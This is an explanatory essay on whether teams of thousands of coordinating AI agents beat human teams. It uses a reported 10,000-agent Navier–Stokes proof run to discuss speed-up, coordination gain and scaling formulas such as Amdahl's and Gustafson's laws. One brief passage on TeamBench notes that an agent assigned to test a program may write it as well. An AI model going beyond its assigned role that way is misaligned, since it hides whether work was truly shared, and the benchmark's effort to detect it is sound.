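# Do ten thousand coordinating AI agents outperform ten thousand people, and why has nobody measured it?

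## What exactly is being asked?

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, running simultaneously and able to message one another, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents needed 88 hours. Nobody knows whether ten thousand capable people would have done as well. OpenAI had no human team to compare with the agents, and it did not repeat the problem with fewer agents.

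### Agents, tokens and teams

The AI models behind this work are programs that read and write text in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Every token a model writes takes computing power, so researchers measure a model's effort in tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion tokens, or close to 100 billion words.

An *agent* is a running instance of such a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, which runs the programs the agent writes. One model can run as thousands of agents at the same time. An agent's context is the information it can take into account at any moment: its instructions, its own earlier reasoning and whatever its tools have returned. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have quite different information.

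Developers run agents in parallel mainly to save time. Current models reason by writing, and they tend to do better the longer they reason before answering. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, compared them to students taking a college entrance exam in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026). A student given five hours will beat the same student given five minutes, he said, but nobody wants to wait three years for a model's response. Developers in a hurry therefore start more agents, much as a company founder in a hurry hires more people. Brown granted that this is less efficient than letting one agent think for longer, because no single agent then has all the context.

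There are reasons besides speed to use several agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that models handle very long contexts badly, so a developer who wants to use more tokens on a problem may have to divide them among several agents. Several agents can also test different strategies at once, which helps on hard problems because nobody can say in advance which steps the solution will take.

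A *team* of agents is several agents working on one task at the same time and able to exchange messages. Journalists often write "swarm", which CBS News's *What is an "AI swarm"* explains as a group of AIs that work together toward a shared goal. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, roles and channels to other agents. In a common design, one coordinating agent hands out subtasks and the others return answers, usually without being able to consult each other. OpenAI instead gives each agent a simple tool for sending messages, which are added to the recipient's context, and lets the agents work out how to organise themselves. Brown described this design in a longer excerpt from the same interview, which 程 (2026) published in Chinese as *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*. So "ten thousand agents" is an incomplete description of a team, because the same model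 might do much better or much worse in another harness.

### Four questions that sound like one

Asking whether 10,000 agents beat 10,000 people compares two kinds of worker. A town could make the same comparison between a hundred typists and a hundred scanners with text-recognition software for transcribing its old parish registers. If the scanners win, the reason may be that one scanner is faster than one typist, rather than anything to do with teamwork. Brown takes a similar view of the Navier–Stokes result. He would give the multi-agent set-up less than 10% of the credit, and he attributed the success to the strength of the underlying model.

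Whether 10,000 agents beat 2,000 is a different question, because the kind of worker stays the same and only the size of the team changes. Suppose one person would need 16 hours to empty a flat, four people would need 4 hours, and eight would need three and a half because they have to queue on the stairs. The *speed-up* of a team is the time one worker needs divided by the time the team needs, which is 4 for four people and about 4.6 for eight. The *marginal speed-up* is the smaller team's time divided by the larger team's, which is about 1.14 for going from four people to eight. A team can therefore have a large speed-up and a marginal speed-up close to 1, so someone who knows only how long eight people took cannot tell how much the last four contributed.

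For agents, the relevant time is the *time to solution*, the clock time from the start of a run until a correct result exists. Brown gave an example from OpenAI's published tests, in which four agents finish some benchmarks twice as fast as one, a speed-up of 2. Each of the four works for half the time, so the customer pays double. The shortfall from a perfect speed-up of 4 is the *parallelisation penalty*. Nobody can work out the speed-up or the penalty for Navier–Stokes. Brown says in 程's transcript that OpenAI has not run the problem with a single agent, and that measuring what 10,000 agents gain over 1,000 would be very hard at such prices. The futurist Ramez Naam makes the same complaint about how people cite the run in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that the number of agents is a count of how many AI researchers ran and doesn't measure what the additional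 ones contributed.

A team may only finish sooner than one agent would, as when ten people paint a fence, or it may also solve problems one agent can't, as when several people carry a grand piano upstairs. It is unclear which the Navier–Stokes run resembles. If the work divided perfectly among the 10,000 agents, a single agent would have needed 880,000 hours, or about a century. If the whole team was only 100 times as fast as one agent, a single agent would have needed about a year. If one agent would never have finished, the speed-up can't be calculated, because there is no single-agent time to compare with the team's.

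A deadline blurs the line between speed and ability, since an answer that takes a century is no use to most of the people who want it. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that speed can sometimes turn into ability. If a team of agents finishes experiments on AI design faster, the agents do not improve, but the next model might. The distinction still matters because a patient user with one agent loses only time if teams are merely faster, but tests of single agents understate what a model can do if teams also solve new problems.

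The last question is whether any gain comes from communication or just from more computing. Twenty people searching a wood for a lost dog will probably find it sooner than one person, even if they never speak, because they cover more ground. If they have phones, they can also avoid searching the same thicket twice, and only that extra time saved comes from communication. For agents, the *coordination gain* is how much more communicating agents achieve than the same number of agents working separately with the same number of tokens.

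Developers' own reports often don't separate the two. Epoch AI cites the Research feature of Anthropic's Claude, in which several agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. The agents may have collaborated well, or a single agent with that many tokens might have closed much of the gap. An *equal-compute comparison* can distinguish these explanations by letting one agent and a team spend the same total number of tokens. (In the wood, the lone searcher gets twenty times as many hours.) *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports such a test on questions that take several steps of reasoning, in which single agents did better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, also kept the task prompts and tools constant, so that only the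 team's structure and the model's capability varied.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why computing and communication need separate names. It compares three ways of using 100 agents: all working alone, one team of 100, and ten teams of ten, keeping the best result from each arrangement. The teams of ten beat the lone agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and beat the team of 100 on all four tasks where a team that large was tested. In these tests, some communication helped, but putting all the agents in one conversation was worse than keeping ten conversations separate. The method requires an automatic checker that can score every attempt, which many problems lack.

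Researchers sometimes use another measure that is easy to confuse with coordination gain. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tests whether a team reaches "strong synergy", meaning that it does at least as well as its best member. This is a sensible test for a committee, but a team can pass it while adding little. A hundred agents that never communicate will also do at least as well as the best of them if somebody picks out the best answer.

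### Ten thousand of what, and for how long?

Giving each side ten thousand members is an odd way to make the comparison fair, because AI agents never sleep and a developer can copy them at will. One could instead give both sides the same amount of money or thinking, which would change the people's side a great deal.

Patel converted the Navier–Stokes run's 130 billion tokens into 4,000 years of one person thinking full-time, which implies roughly 200 words of thought a minute. The blogger Simon Willison priced 300 billion tokens at $15 million, using the public rates for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. The real cost may be very different, since the run used an unreleased model. OpenAI's executives told reporters only that it was in the "millions of dollars", as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit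 controversy* (2026). As a round number, suppose a capable person costs $50 an hour.

| What both sides get in equal measure | What that leaves each of 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Clock time: 88 hours | about 29 hours of work, at eight hours a day |
| Thinking: 4,000 person-years, by Patel's conversion | about five months of full-time work |
| Money: $6.5 million | about 13 hours of work |

Ten thousand strangers with 13 hours each would hardly have time to decide who does what. With five months they could run seminars, split into groups and give up on bad ideas. The agents might well win one of these matches and lose the other. Patel's conversion is very rough. If a minute of an expert's thought is worth ten minutes of a model's writing, the five months become two weeks. The headcount itself is also questionable, because the $6.5 million in the money row would pay 65 people for a year, which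 most research directors would probably prefer to 10,000 people for a day and a half.

Money is the natural unit for whoever pays the bill. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, measures an AI's effort as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. According to the post, human cost isn't a deeply fundamental quantity, but it does correspond to economic usefulness. A scientist racing a rival would care about clock time and might ignore the cost.

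Even with the unit settled, the winner can depend on the size of the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared expert human contestants with coding agents on tasks from a programming contest, under the same judge. The people gained more from extra time. They learned about the problem as they worked, whereas the agents improved about as much as they would have by making separate attempts and keeping the best one. If that carries over to large groups, which is far from certain, a short contest would favour agents more than a long one would. Brown raised a related worry on the podcast No Priors, in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. A model with a budget of $10,000 can do much more than the same model with $10, so it is unclear which budget to judge it at. In the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposed replacing single scores with curves that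 plot performance against the amount of computing used. Comparing people with agents would require a curve for each, and the two might well cross.

The question also has to specify which people. Ten thousand specialists in fluid equations are very different from ten thousand passers-by, and on a problem like Navier–Stokes, only a comparison with the specialists would be worth running.

### Which tasks would test a team at all?

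A task tests teamwork only if no member can do it alone in the time allowed and its parts depend on one another, so that what one member finds changes what another should do next. Many large jobs don't meet the second condition. Ten thousand people can count ten million ballots quickly, but each counts a pile alone, and adding up the totals is trivial.

A task also makes a poor test if its parts depend too much on one another. Brown says that research reports drawing on many web pages split up extremely well and mathematics splits fairly well, but he guesses that novels hardly split at all. Ten thousand agents writing one novel would probably gain about as little as ten thousand people would. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more researchers speed up progress only as far as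 the work divides into different useful pieces that people or agents can do at the same time and then recombine. The pieces have to be different because two teams that write the same paper add only one paper. Some steps also have to wait for others. He notes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody must find each improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds.

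A task meant for a team can also turn out not to be collective in practice. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *TeamBench* that a team's pass rate can hide whether the agents coordinated or one of them effectively did another's work. Most developers assign roles only by instruction, so nothing stops an agent told to test a program from writing it as well. TeamBench therefore enforces the separation between roles.

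## What happened when ten thousand agents worked on one problem?

OpenAI described in some detail what its researchers did during the Navier–Stokes run. It published little about what the agents did among themselves except totals: how many agents there were, how much they wrote and how many messages they sent. These totals allow some useful arithmetic but don't show what the last few thousand agents contributed.

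### The run, from 1 to 6 September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air, water and blood move, treating a fluid as a continuous substance and ignoring its molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed within a finite time. They call this a singularity, or a "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each one.

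By OpenAI's account, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems and some they expected to be easier.

The researchers divided the agents into groups of various sizes. Each agent could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message the other agents in its own group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the fluid's motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

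One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours. They proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even when no outside force acts on it, which surprised OpenAI's researchers. (Some press reports put the number of agents at 1,000. OpenAI's own figure is nearly 100, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* repeats it.)

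After this, the researchers thought Navier–Stokes was their best chance, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. During the effort they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and after some time they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group for use in follow-up prompts. The group that succeeded, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance.

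That group found its proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The proof establishes versions C and D. It describes a vortex that spirals inward under a smooth outside force, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

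So the time to solution is either 88 or 105 hours, depending on what counts as the finish. The choice matters because, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Since the computer checked the Lean version, 105 hours is the stricter measure.

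### What the totals imply

The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens, including their reasoning but not the text they read, and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours in total. On average, each agent would have written 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, and sent 270 messages, or about one every 20 minutes.

Each agent sent an average of one message every 20 minutes and produced about 48,000 tokens, or roughly 36,000 words, for each message it sent. OpenAI doesn't say how long the messages were. If they averaged 500 tokens, they made up about 1% of everything the agents wrote, and the rest was mostly agents working things out on their own.

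The messages could still be important. A single warning that an approach can't work could save a thousand agents a day each. The Navier–Stokes agents may also have communicated more than the others did. Across all the problems it attempted, OpenAI counted 300 billion output tokens and 4.9 million messages. Subtracting the Navier–Stokes share leaves 170 billion tokens and 2.2 million messages, or about 77,000 tokens per message. Relative to how much they wrote, the Navier–Stokes agents sent messages about 1.6 times as often as the others. Perhaps agents in larger groups have more to tell one another, or this problem gave them more to discuss.

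Assuming that all 10,000 agents ran throughout probably overstates how long they worked. The Euler group needed about 50 hours, and OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler result, so the enlarged group worked for at most about 38 of the 88 hours. OpenAI doesn't report how the successful group grew, so the table below compares two simple cases. The second assumes that the agents wrote all their tokens and messages in the last 38 hours, which errs in the other direction.

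| | 10,000 agents for all 88 hours | 10,000 agents for the last 38 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 880,000 | 380,000 |
| Writing speed of each agent | 41 tokens a second | 95 tokens a second |
| Time between an agent's messages | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Agent-hours as working years of 2,000 hours | 440 | 190 |
| Tokens as years of human thought, by Patel's conversion | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The last two rows are both attempts to express the run in human terms, but in the first case they give 440 and 4,000 years. The full-time thinker in Patel's conversion gets through about 4.5 tokens a second, at 2,000 working hours a year. The agents wrote about 41 tokens a second, roughly nine times as many, which explains the whole gap.

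Neither conversion measures how much mathematics anyone did. Counting hours treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's, even though the agent writes far more in that time. Counting tokens treats every word the agent writes as work, even though a model may need several pages to conclude that an idea is hopeless, which a mathematician may see at a glance.

Patel's figure also doesn't depend on the size of the team. If 5,000 agents had written the same 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, the 440 years would fall to 220, but the 4,000 would not change. Dividing 4,000 years by 88 hours gives about 400,000, but this doesn't show that research now goes that many times as fast. The journalist 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, warns against this kind of inference because agents duplicate one another's work and lose some effort to communication and coordination.

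### Why the run is a demonstration and not a measurement

The run shows that a team of about 10,000 agents can resolve a famous open problem in less than four days, which few people would have predicted before September. But a smaller team might also have been enough.

Patel told Brown that he was surprised not to see a bigger parallelisation penalty, then added that maybe there was a big one. His second thought deserves more weight, because nothing in OpenAI's account rules out a big penalty. If 9,000 of the agents had spent the whole time repeating the work of the other 1,000, OpenAI would have announced the same proof after the same 88 hours.

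To find out what the extra agents added, OpenAI would have to run the problem again with a smaller team and keep everything else the same. Comparing the run with the Euler result can't show this, because the two problems are different. About 100 agents produced the Euler result in 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, and the Navier–Stokes run used up to 176 times as many. Navier–Stokes may have been a far harder problem, or most of the additional agents may have been redundant.

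The other Navier–Stokes groups don't help much either, because they varied in their instructions as well as their size. A group trying to prove that the motion always stays smooth won't find a proof that it can break down, however many agents it has. OpenAI would also need to publish each group's size and progress before anyone could make even a rough comparison.

The change of model also makes the result hard to explain. OpenAI says that the model kept improving as its training continued, and it moved the agents to a newer version partway through. The newer version might have found the proof with 100 agents, or it might have made little difference.

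It is also unclear how much the earlier Euler result helped. The rumour that started OpenAI's effort turned out to concern two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, who had been working on closely related problems. At a briefing reported by Scientific American, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's, but the same report describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as following a method similar to theirs. If both descriptions are right, the Navier–Stokes proof probably drew less on OpenAI's own Euler proof than the order of events suggests, and the Euler result may have helped mainly by showing the researchers where to direct their agents. This remains a guess, because OpenAI's written account describes its proofs as significantly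 different from the pair's.

All of these efforts built on earlier work by people. Quanta Magazine traces the successful approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution that contains a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their construction was too irregular to meet the terms of the Millennium problem. Finding a smooth force was the main remaining obstacle. The 88 hours therefore cover only the last stage of an approach that two people had spent years developing. A fair comparison would give ten thousand human mathematicians the same starting point.

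Buckmaster and Alpöge's project is the closest human comparison, though it is a loose one. They worked with a variety of AI models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster described progress over most of the past year as slow. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations with an outside force, and they say they also have an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Two people with AI help therefore came fairly close to the result OpenAI reached with 10,000 agents, but took much longer. Nobody knows how far they would have got without AI, or with fifty more colleagues.

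Buckmaster has publicly asked whether his private material in Codex helped OpenAI's agents, Axios reported. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

People also did part of the coordinating during the run. Agents could message only their own group, so merging ideas across groups depended on the researchers and Codex. If a small group's idea turned out to be what the large group needed, some of the benefit would come from communication that the agents didn't arrange themselves. A test of coordination gain would have to leave this help out or give the same help to agents working alone.

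And OpenAI has reported only one successful run. How long a difficult search takes can depend heavily on luck, such as how early an agent tries the right idea. A second run with the same model and number of agents might take 40 hours or 400. Without repeats, a comparison run with 1,000 agents would be hard to interpret, because a difference of a day or two could be chance.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes also lacked a comparison with a smaller team. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years for one person. Database searches are so easy to divide that 950 agents might do just as well without communicating.

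### How much of the credit belongs to the team?

Brown is more cautious about the run than many who cite it. He told Patel that "we don't have very good science" on teams of this size. OpenAI's published tests stop at about 16 agents, and the Navier–Stokes team was more than 600 times as large.

The rest of the exchange appears in a Chinese translation by 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*. When Brown said that pushing such tests to 10,000 agents was very hard because of the cost, Patel objected that OpenAI had just run that many over a weekend. Brown replied that this was only one data point, and that if OpenAI some day gave Navier–Stokes to a single agent, that would be just one more. He would rather test teams of 64, 128 and 256 agents systematically and look for a trend. Understanding AI naturally concludes from his remarks that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

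Brown was much more definite when he gave the multi-agent set-up less than 10% of the credit. He said teams of agents get more attention than they deserve because they are new and eye-catching. His opinion deserves some weight, since people seldom play down their own speciality. But he had just explained that nobody has done the experiments that could support such a figure, so the 10% is an informed judgement rather than an estimate from data.

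It is also unclear what the 10% refers to. The model and the number of agents work only in combination, so credit doesn't divide neatly between them. Ten thousand agents running a much weaker model would presumably have found nothing, while a single agent running the strong model might have found the proof eventually, but perhaps not for years. Understanding AI suggests Brown means that one instance of the model would probably have found the proof in the end, and that the team found it sooner. On that reading, he could be right that the team added little ability, even if it saved a great deal of time.

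The Euler result gives his view some support. About 100 agents settled a major question in two days, so the model didn't need thousands of agents to do important mathematics. More support came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 major mathematical problems, again from an unreleased model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result took about three hours of use of ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot.

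These manuscripts show how much one agent can do, but they are weak evidence of its limits because they cover only problems on which the model made progress. Navier–Stokes may be a different kind of problem. OpenAI also didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, so nobody outside the company can work out how a problem's difficulty relates to the effort it took. Knowing that would at least help in guessing how long a single agent would need for Navier–Stokes.

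Another of Brown's remarks fits poorly with his low figure for the team. He measures the difficulty of a mathematical task by how long a human mathematician would need, and he told Patel that the tasks AI models can do grow about tenfold in length each year. In 许's account, his examples run from simple word problems that take five seconds to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, that take about 100 minutes. Extending this trend, he had expected a Millennium problem to be solved around 2028. If the trend is right, the Navier–Stokes proof arrived as much as two years early, which means the system handled a task up to 100 times as long as Brown expected for 2026. An unusually good model could account for this, and Brown believes it does. But a team of 10,000 agents that worked even 100 times as fast as one agent could also account for much of it.

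## How much faster should work go when workers are added?

If work divided perfectly, 10,000 workers would finish a job in a fifth of the time that 2,000 need. Engineers and economists have several formulas for work that doesn't divide perfectly, most of them much older than AI agents. Depending on the formula, the extra 8,000 workers speed the job up almost fivefold, make hardly any difference, or slow it down.

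To compare the formulas, suppose a job would take one worker 100,000 hours, or about 11 years without a break. If the work divided perfectly, 2,000 workers would need 50 hours and 10,000 would need 10. The arithmetic is the same whether the workers are people, computer processors or AI agents.

### The same loss at every doubling

The simplest formula is a power law. Output per hour grows as N to the power λ (lambda), where N is the number of workers, so the time for a fixed job is

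T(N) = T(1) / N^λ

If λ is 1 there is no penalty, and if it is 0 extra workers add nothing. Making the team five times as large divides the time by 5^λ, whether the team grows from 2 to 10 or from 2,000 to 10,000. The marginal speed-up is therefore 5 for λ = 1, about 3.1 for λ = 0.7 and 2.2 for λ = 0.5. (Brown's example of four agents finishing twice as fast as one corresponds to λ = 0.5.)

The customer pays for all N workers for the whole job, so the total cost grows as N^(1−λ). Going from 2,000 workers to 10,000 raises the cost by 62% if λ is 0.7 and more than doubles it if λ is 0.5. Naam calculates that doubling the output takes 4 times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1.

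Economists use the power law for research. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss the "stepping on toes" effect. Two researchers may discover the same improvement in inkjet printing without knowing of each other, or companies may knowingly duplicate one another's work because they are racing for a patent. Models of AI-driven research have adopted the formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) keeps the economists' name for λ, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls it a parallelization penalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 3/4, which would make the marginal speed-up about 3.3.

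The power law fits work where the main loss comes from overlap that worsens gradually. But λ in these models describes the research effort of a whole economy or field, and applying it to one team working on one problem is a leap. It is also unclear why λ should stay the same for any number of workers. With λ = 0.5, ten billion workers would finish the 11-year job in an hour. Trammell thinks this kind of extrapolation is implausible, partly because some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Buying more computers doesn't shorten that wait, although buying faster ones does.

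### Work that has to wait its turn

A formula for this kind of waiting goes back to a 1967 paper by Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who doubted that combining many processors was the way to build faster computers. He found that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs went on housekeeping, such as moving data around. He thought programmers might halve that share in a specialised system but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Because the housekeeping seemed to be sequential, he concluded that parallel processing could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast.

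Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Others later wrote his argument as

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

where s is the *serial fraction*, the share of the task that workers must do in sequence, however many of them there are. As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s and never exceeds it.

If 0.1% of the imaginary job is serial, 100 of its 100,000 hours can't be shared. Then 2,000 workers need about 150 hours, 100 for the serial part and 50 for the rest, while 10,000 workers need about 110, a marginal speed-up of 1.36. If 1% is serial, the times are about 1,050 and 1,010 hours, so adding 8,000 workers gives a marginal speed-up of only 1.04, even though 99% of the job can be shared.

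Amdahl's law fits tasks with steps that must follow one another. In the Navier–Stokes run, the 17 hours of writing and verifying the Lean proof had to come after the search for a proof, however many agents did the searching. People can also be the serial part. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) replaces s with the share of a task new enough to need human judgement, so extra agents help only with the routine remainder.

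*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team received twenty programming subtasks, and the researchers controlled how many depended on one another. When 90% of the work could run in parallel, Amdahl's law limits five agents to 3.6 times the speed of one. Agents running on OpenAI's and Google's models fell clearly short of that limit, but agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it. When most subtasks depended on others, extra agents brought almost no gain. These results are roughly what one would expect, because the law counts only the waiting built into the task and leaves out the time lost to coordination.

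Poorly arranged tools can cause waiting too. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system with over a thousand agent sessions, agents had to reserve a graphics processor to test their programs. They held the reservation during preparatory steps that didn't need the processor, so about five requests were waiting for each processor even though the processors were busy only about 13% of the time. After the developers moved the preparation out of the reserved period and made several other changes at once, the number of programs tested per hour rose by a factor of 3.6. Adding agents instead would probably have only lengthened the queue, though the developers didn't test this. So the serial fraction depends on the harness as well as the task, and developers can sometimes reduce it.

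### Larger teams with larger problems

Two decades after Amdahl, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups that his law seemed to rule out. Three physical simulations at Sandia National Laboratories had serial fractions between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such fractions on 1,024 processors, but the paper reported 1,016 to 1,021.

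His explanation was that people with a larger computer seldom run the same problem faster. They run a larger one, such as a more detailed simulation, in about the same time. Loading the program takes as long as before, while the part that can run in parallel grows with the machine. Gustafson therefore measured

Scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

where s′ is the serial share of the time the *whole team* spends, whereas Amdahl's s is a share of the time a single worker would need. If s′ is 1%, then 2,000 workers do about 1,980 times as much as one worker could in the same time, and 10,000 workers do 9,900 times as much.

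The two formulas agree when applied to the same problem. If a problem is large enough to keep 10,000 workers busy 99% of the time, its serial part is only about a millionth of the time one worker would need for the whole problem. With that serial fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of 9,900.

Gustafson's reply helps only if the problem can grow. A weather forecast can always use a finer grid, but a developer can't make the Navier–Stokes problem five times larger to occupy more agents. A company working on many open problems at once, as OpenAI did at the start of its effort, is closer to Gustafson's case because it can give new problems to the added agents.

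*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) illustrates his point with agents that repair software. With 4 modules to repair, a single agent needed an estimated 2.4 minutes and parallel agents needed 3.5. With 32 modules, the single agent needed 15.3 minutes and the parallel agents needed 4.1, so they were 3.7 times as fast. The speedup also depended on how long it took to check the repairs. With 8 modules, the parallel agents were 1.4 times as fast as a single agent if checks were instantaneous, but slower if each check took five minutes.

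### Costs that grow with the number of pairs

In both Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas, an extra worker never does any harm. Anyone who has tried to write a document with a large committee may find this optimistic. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, discusses a formula called the Universal Scalability Law, which adds a cost for every pair of workers that must keep their information consistent:

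Speed-up = N / (1 + q(N − 1) + cN(N − 1))

In this formula, q stands for queueing and c for the delay each pair of workers adds. If c is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with q as the serial fraction. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of workers, so 2,000 workers form about 2 million pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. Output therefore peaks at √((1 − q)/c) workers when c is above zero, and falls beyond that.

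Even a little coordination between each pair of workers can make a larger team slower. Suppose there is no queueing and c, which measures that coordination, is one ten-millionth. In the imaginary job, each additional worker adds 36 seconds of coordination to the finishing time. With 2,000 workers, the job takes 70 hours, 50 for the work and 20 for coordination. With 10,000, it takes 110 hours, 10 for the work and 100 for coordination. The fastest team has about 3,160 workers and takes 63 hours.

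Gunther compares the pair term to Brooks's law, Frederick Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The formula fits tasks in which everyone changes the same data, such as an online booking system. The same problem can arise when many agents edit a proof at once. *Danus* (2026) describes a system of agents for mathematics. Its developers found that adding workers to their earlier design failed because all of them edited a single plan of the proof and interfered with one another. They then split the proof into separate facts, each of which one worker could own.

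The experiments by Wang and colleagues show some sign of such a peak, since single teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks. But the evidence is thin because these large teams had only one to five runs at each size, and the index of their shared forum listed only the newest and unread posts. The experiments also measured the quality of results, whereas Gunther's formula concerns speed.

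The Navier–Stokes team probably didn't need every pair of agents to stay consistent. The 10,000 agents formed about 50 million pairs but sent only 2.7 million messages. Unless agents often sent one message to many recipients, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message. The effort spent on coordination may therefore have grown much more slowly than the number of pairs.

With a serial fraction of 0.1%, Amdahl's formula gives 110 hours for 10,000 workers, the same as Gunther's in this example. But for 2,000 workers, Amdahl's formula gives 150 hours and Gunther's gives 70. Adding the last 8,000 workers therefore saves 40 hours under Amdahl's formula but adds 40 hours under Gunther's.

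### When success depends on luck

The formulas so far assume a fixed amount of work to divide among the workers. Much research is more like looking for lost keys, where how long it takes depends on when somebody happens to look in the right place.

Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied computer programs that return only correct answers but take an unpredictable time to find them. One can run many independent copies and stop as soon as the first succeeds. Suppose every copy needs a minimum time m before it can succeed, followed by a random search that takes L hours on average. If a copy is equally likely to succeed in each hour of the search, then

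Expected time = m + L/N

because N copies have N times as many chances per hour. With a minimum of 40 hours and an average search of 100,000, a team of 2,000 would need 90 hours and a team of 10,000 would need 50. The marginal speed-up is 1.8. No number of agents could get below 40 hours.

This is the same curve as Amdahl's, with the minimum time in place of the serial work. But 10,000 of these agents are about 2,000 times as fast as one even though they never exchange messages or divide up the work.

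The formula for the speed-up depends on how a search's running time varies by chance. According to *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024), researchers have proved that N copies are N times as fast only for searches with no minimum time and the same chance of success at every moment. Truchet and colleagues also considered searches whose running times vary in other ways. Their predictions matched the measured speed-ups very well up to 100 processor cores, but were off by about 20% at up to 256.

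In the example with the 40-hour minimum, 10,000 agents take 50 hours on average. For 2,000 agents, the random part of the search alone averages 50 hours, but it varies so much that 18% of their runs would finish in less than 50 hours in total.

The search also has to be able to succeed. In one *Danus* run, seven workers established 3,157 verified facts in five days, of which 664 supported the final theorem, so the system had the capacity to explore widely. But its developers found that extra workers didn't help when the solution needed an idea that no single call to the model would propose. In that case, L in the formula is infinite, and dividing it by 10,000 makes no difference.

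Some tasks have no moment of success at all. A program can always run a little faster, so additional attempts improve the best result instead of shortening the search. Wang and colleagues assume that the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which gives

Expected best score = average + a(N) × standard deviation

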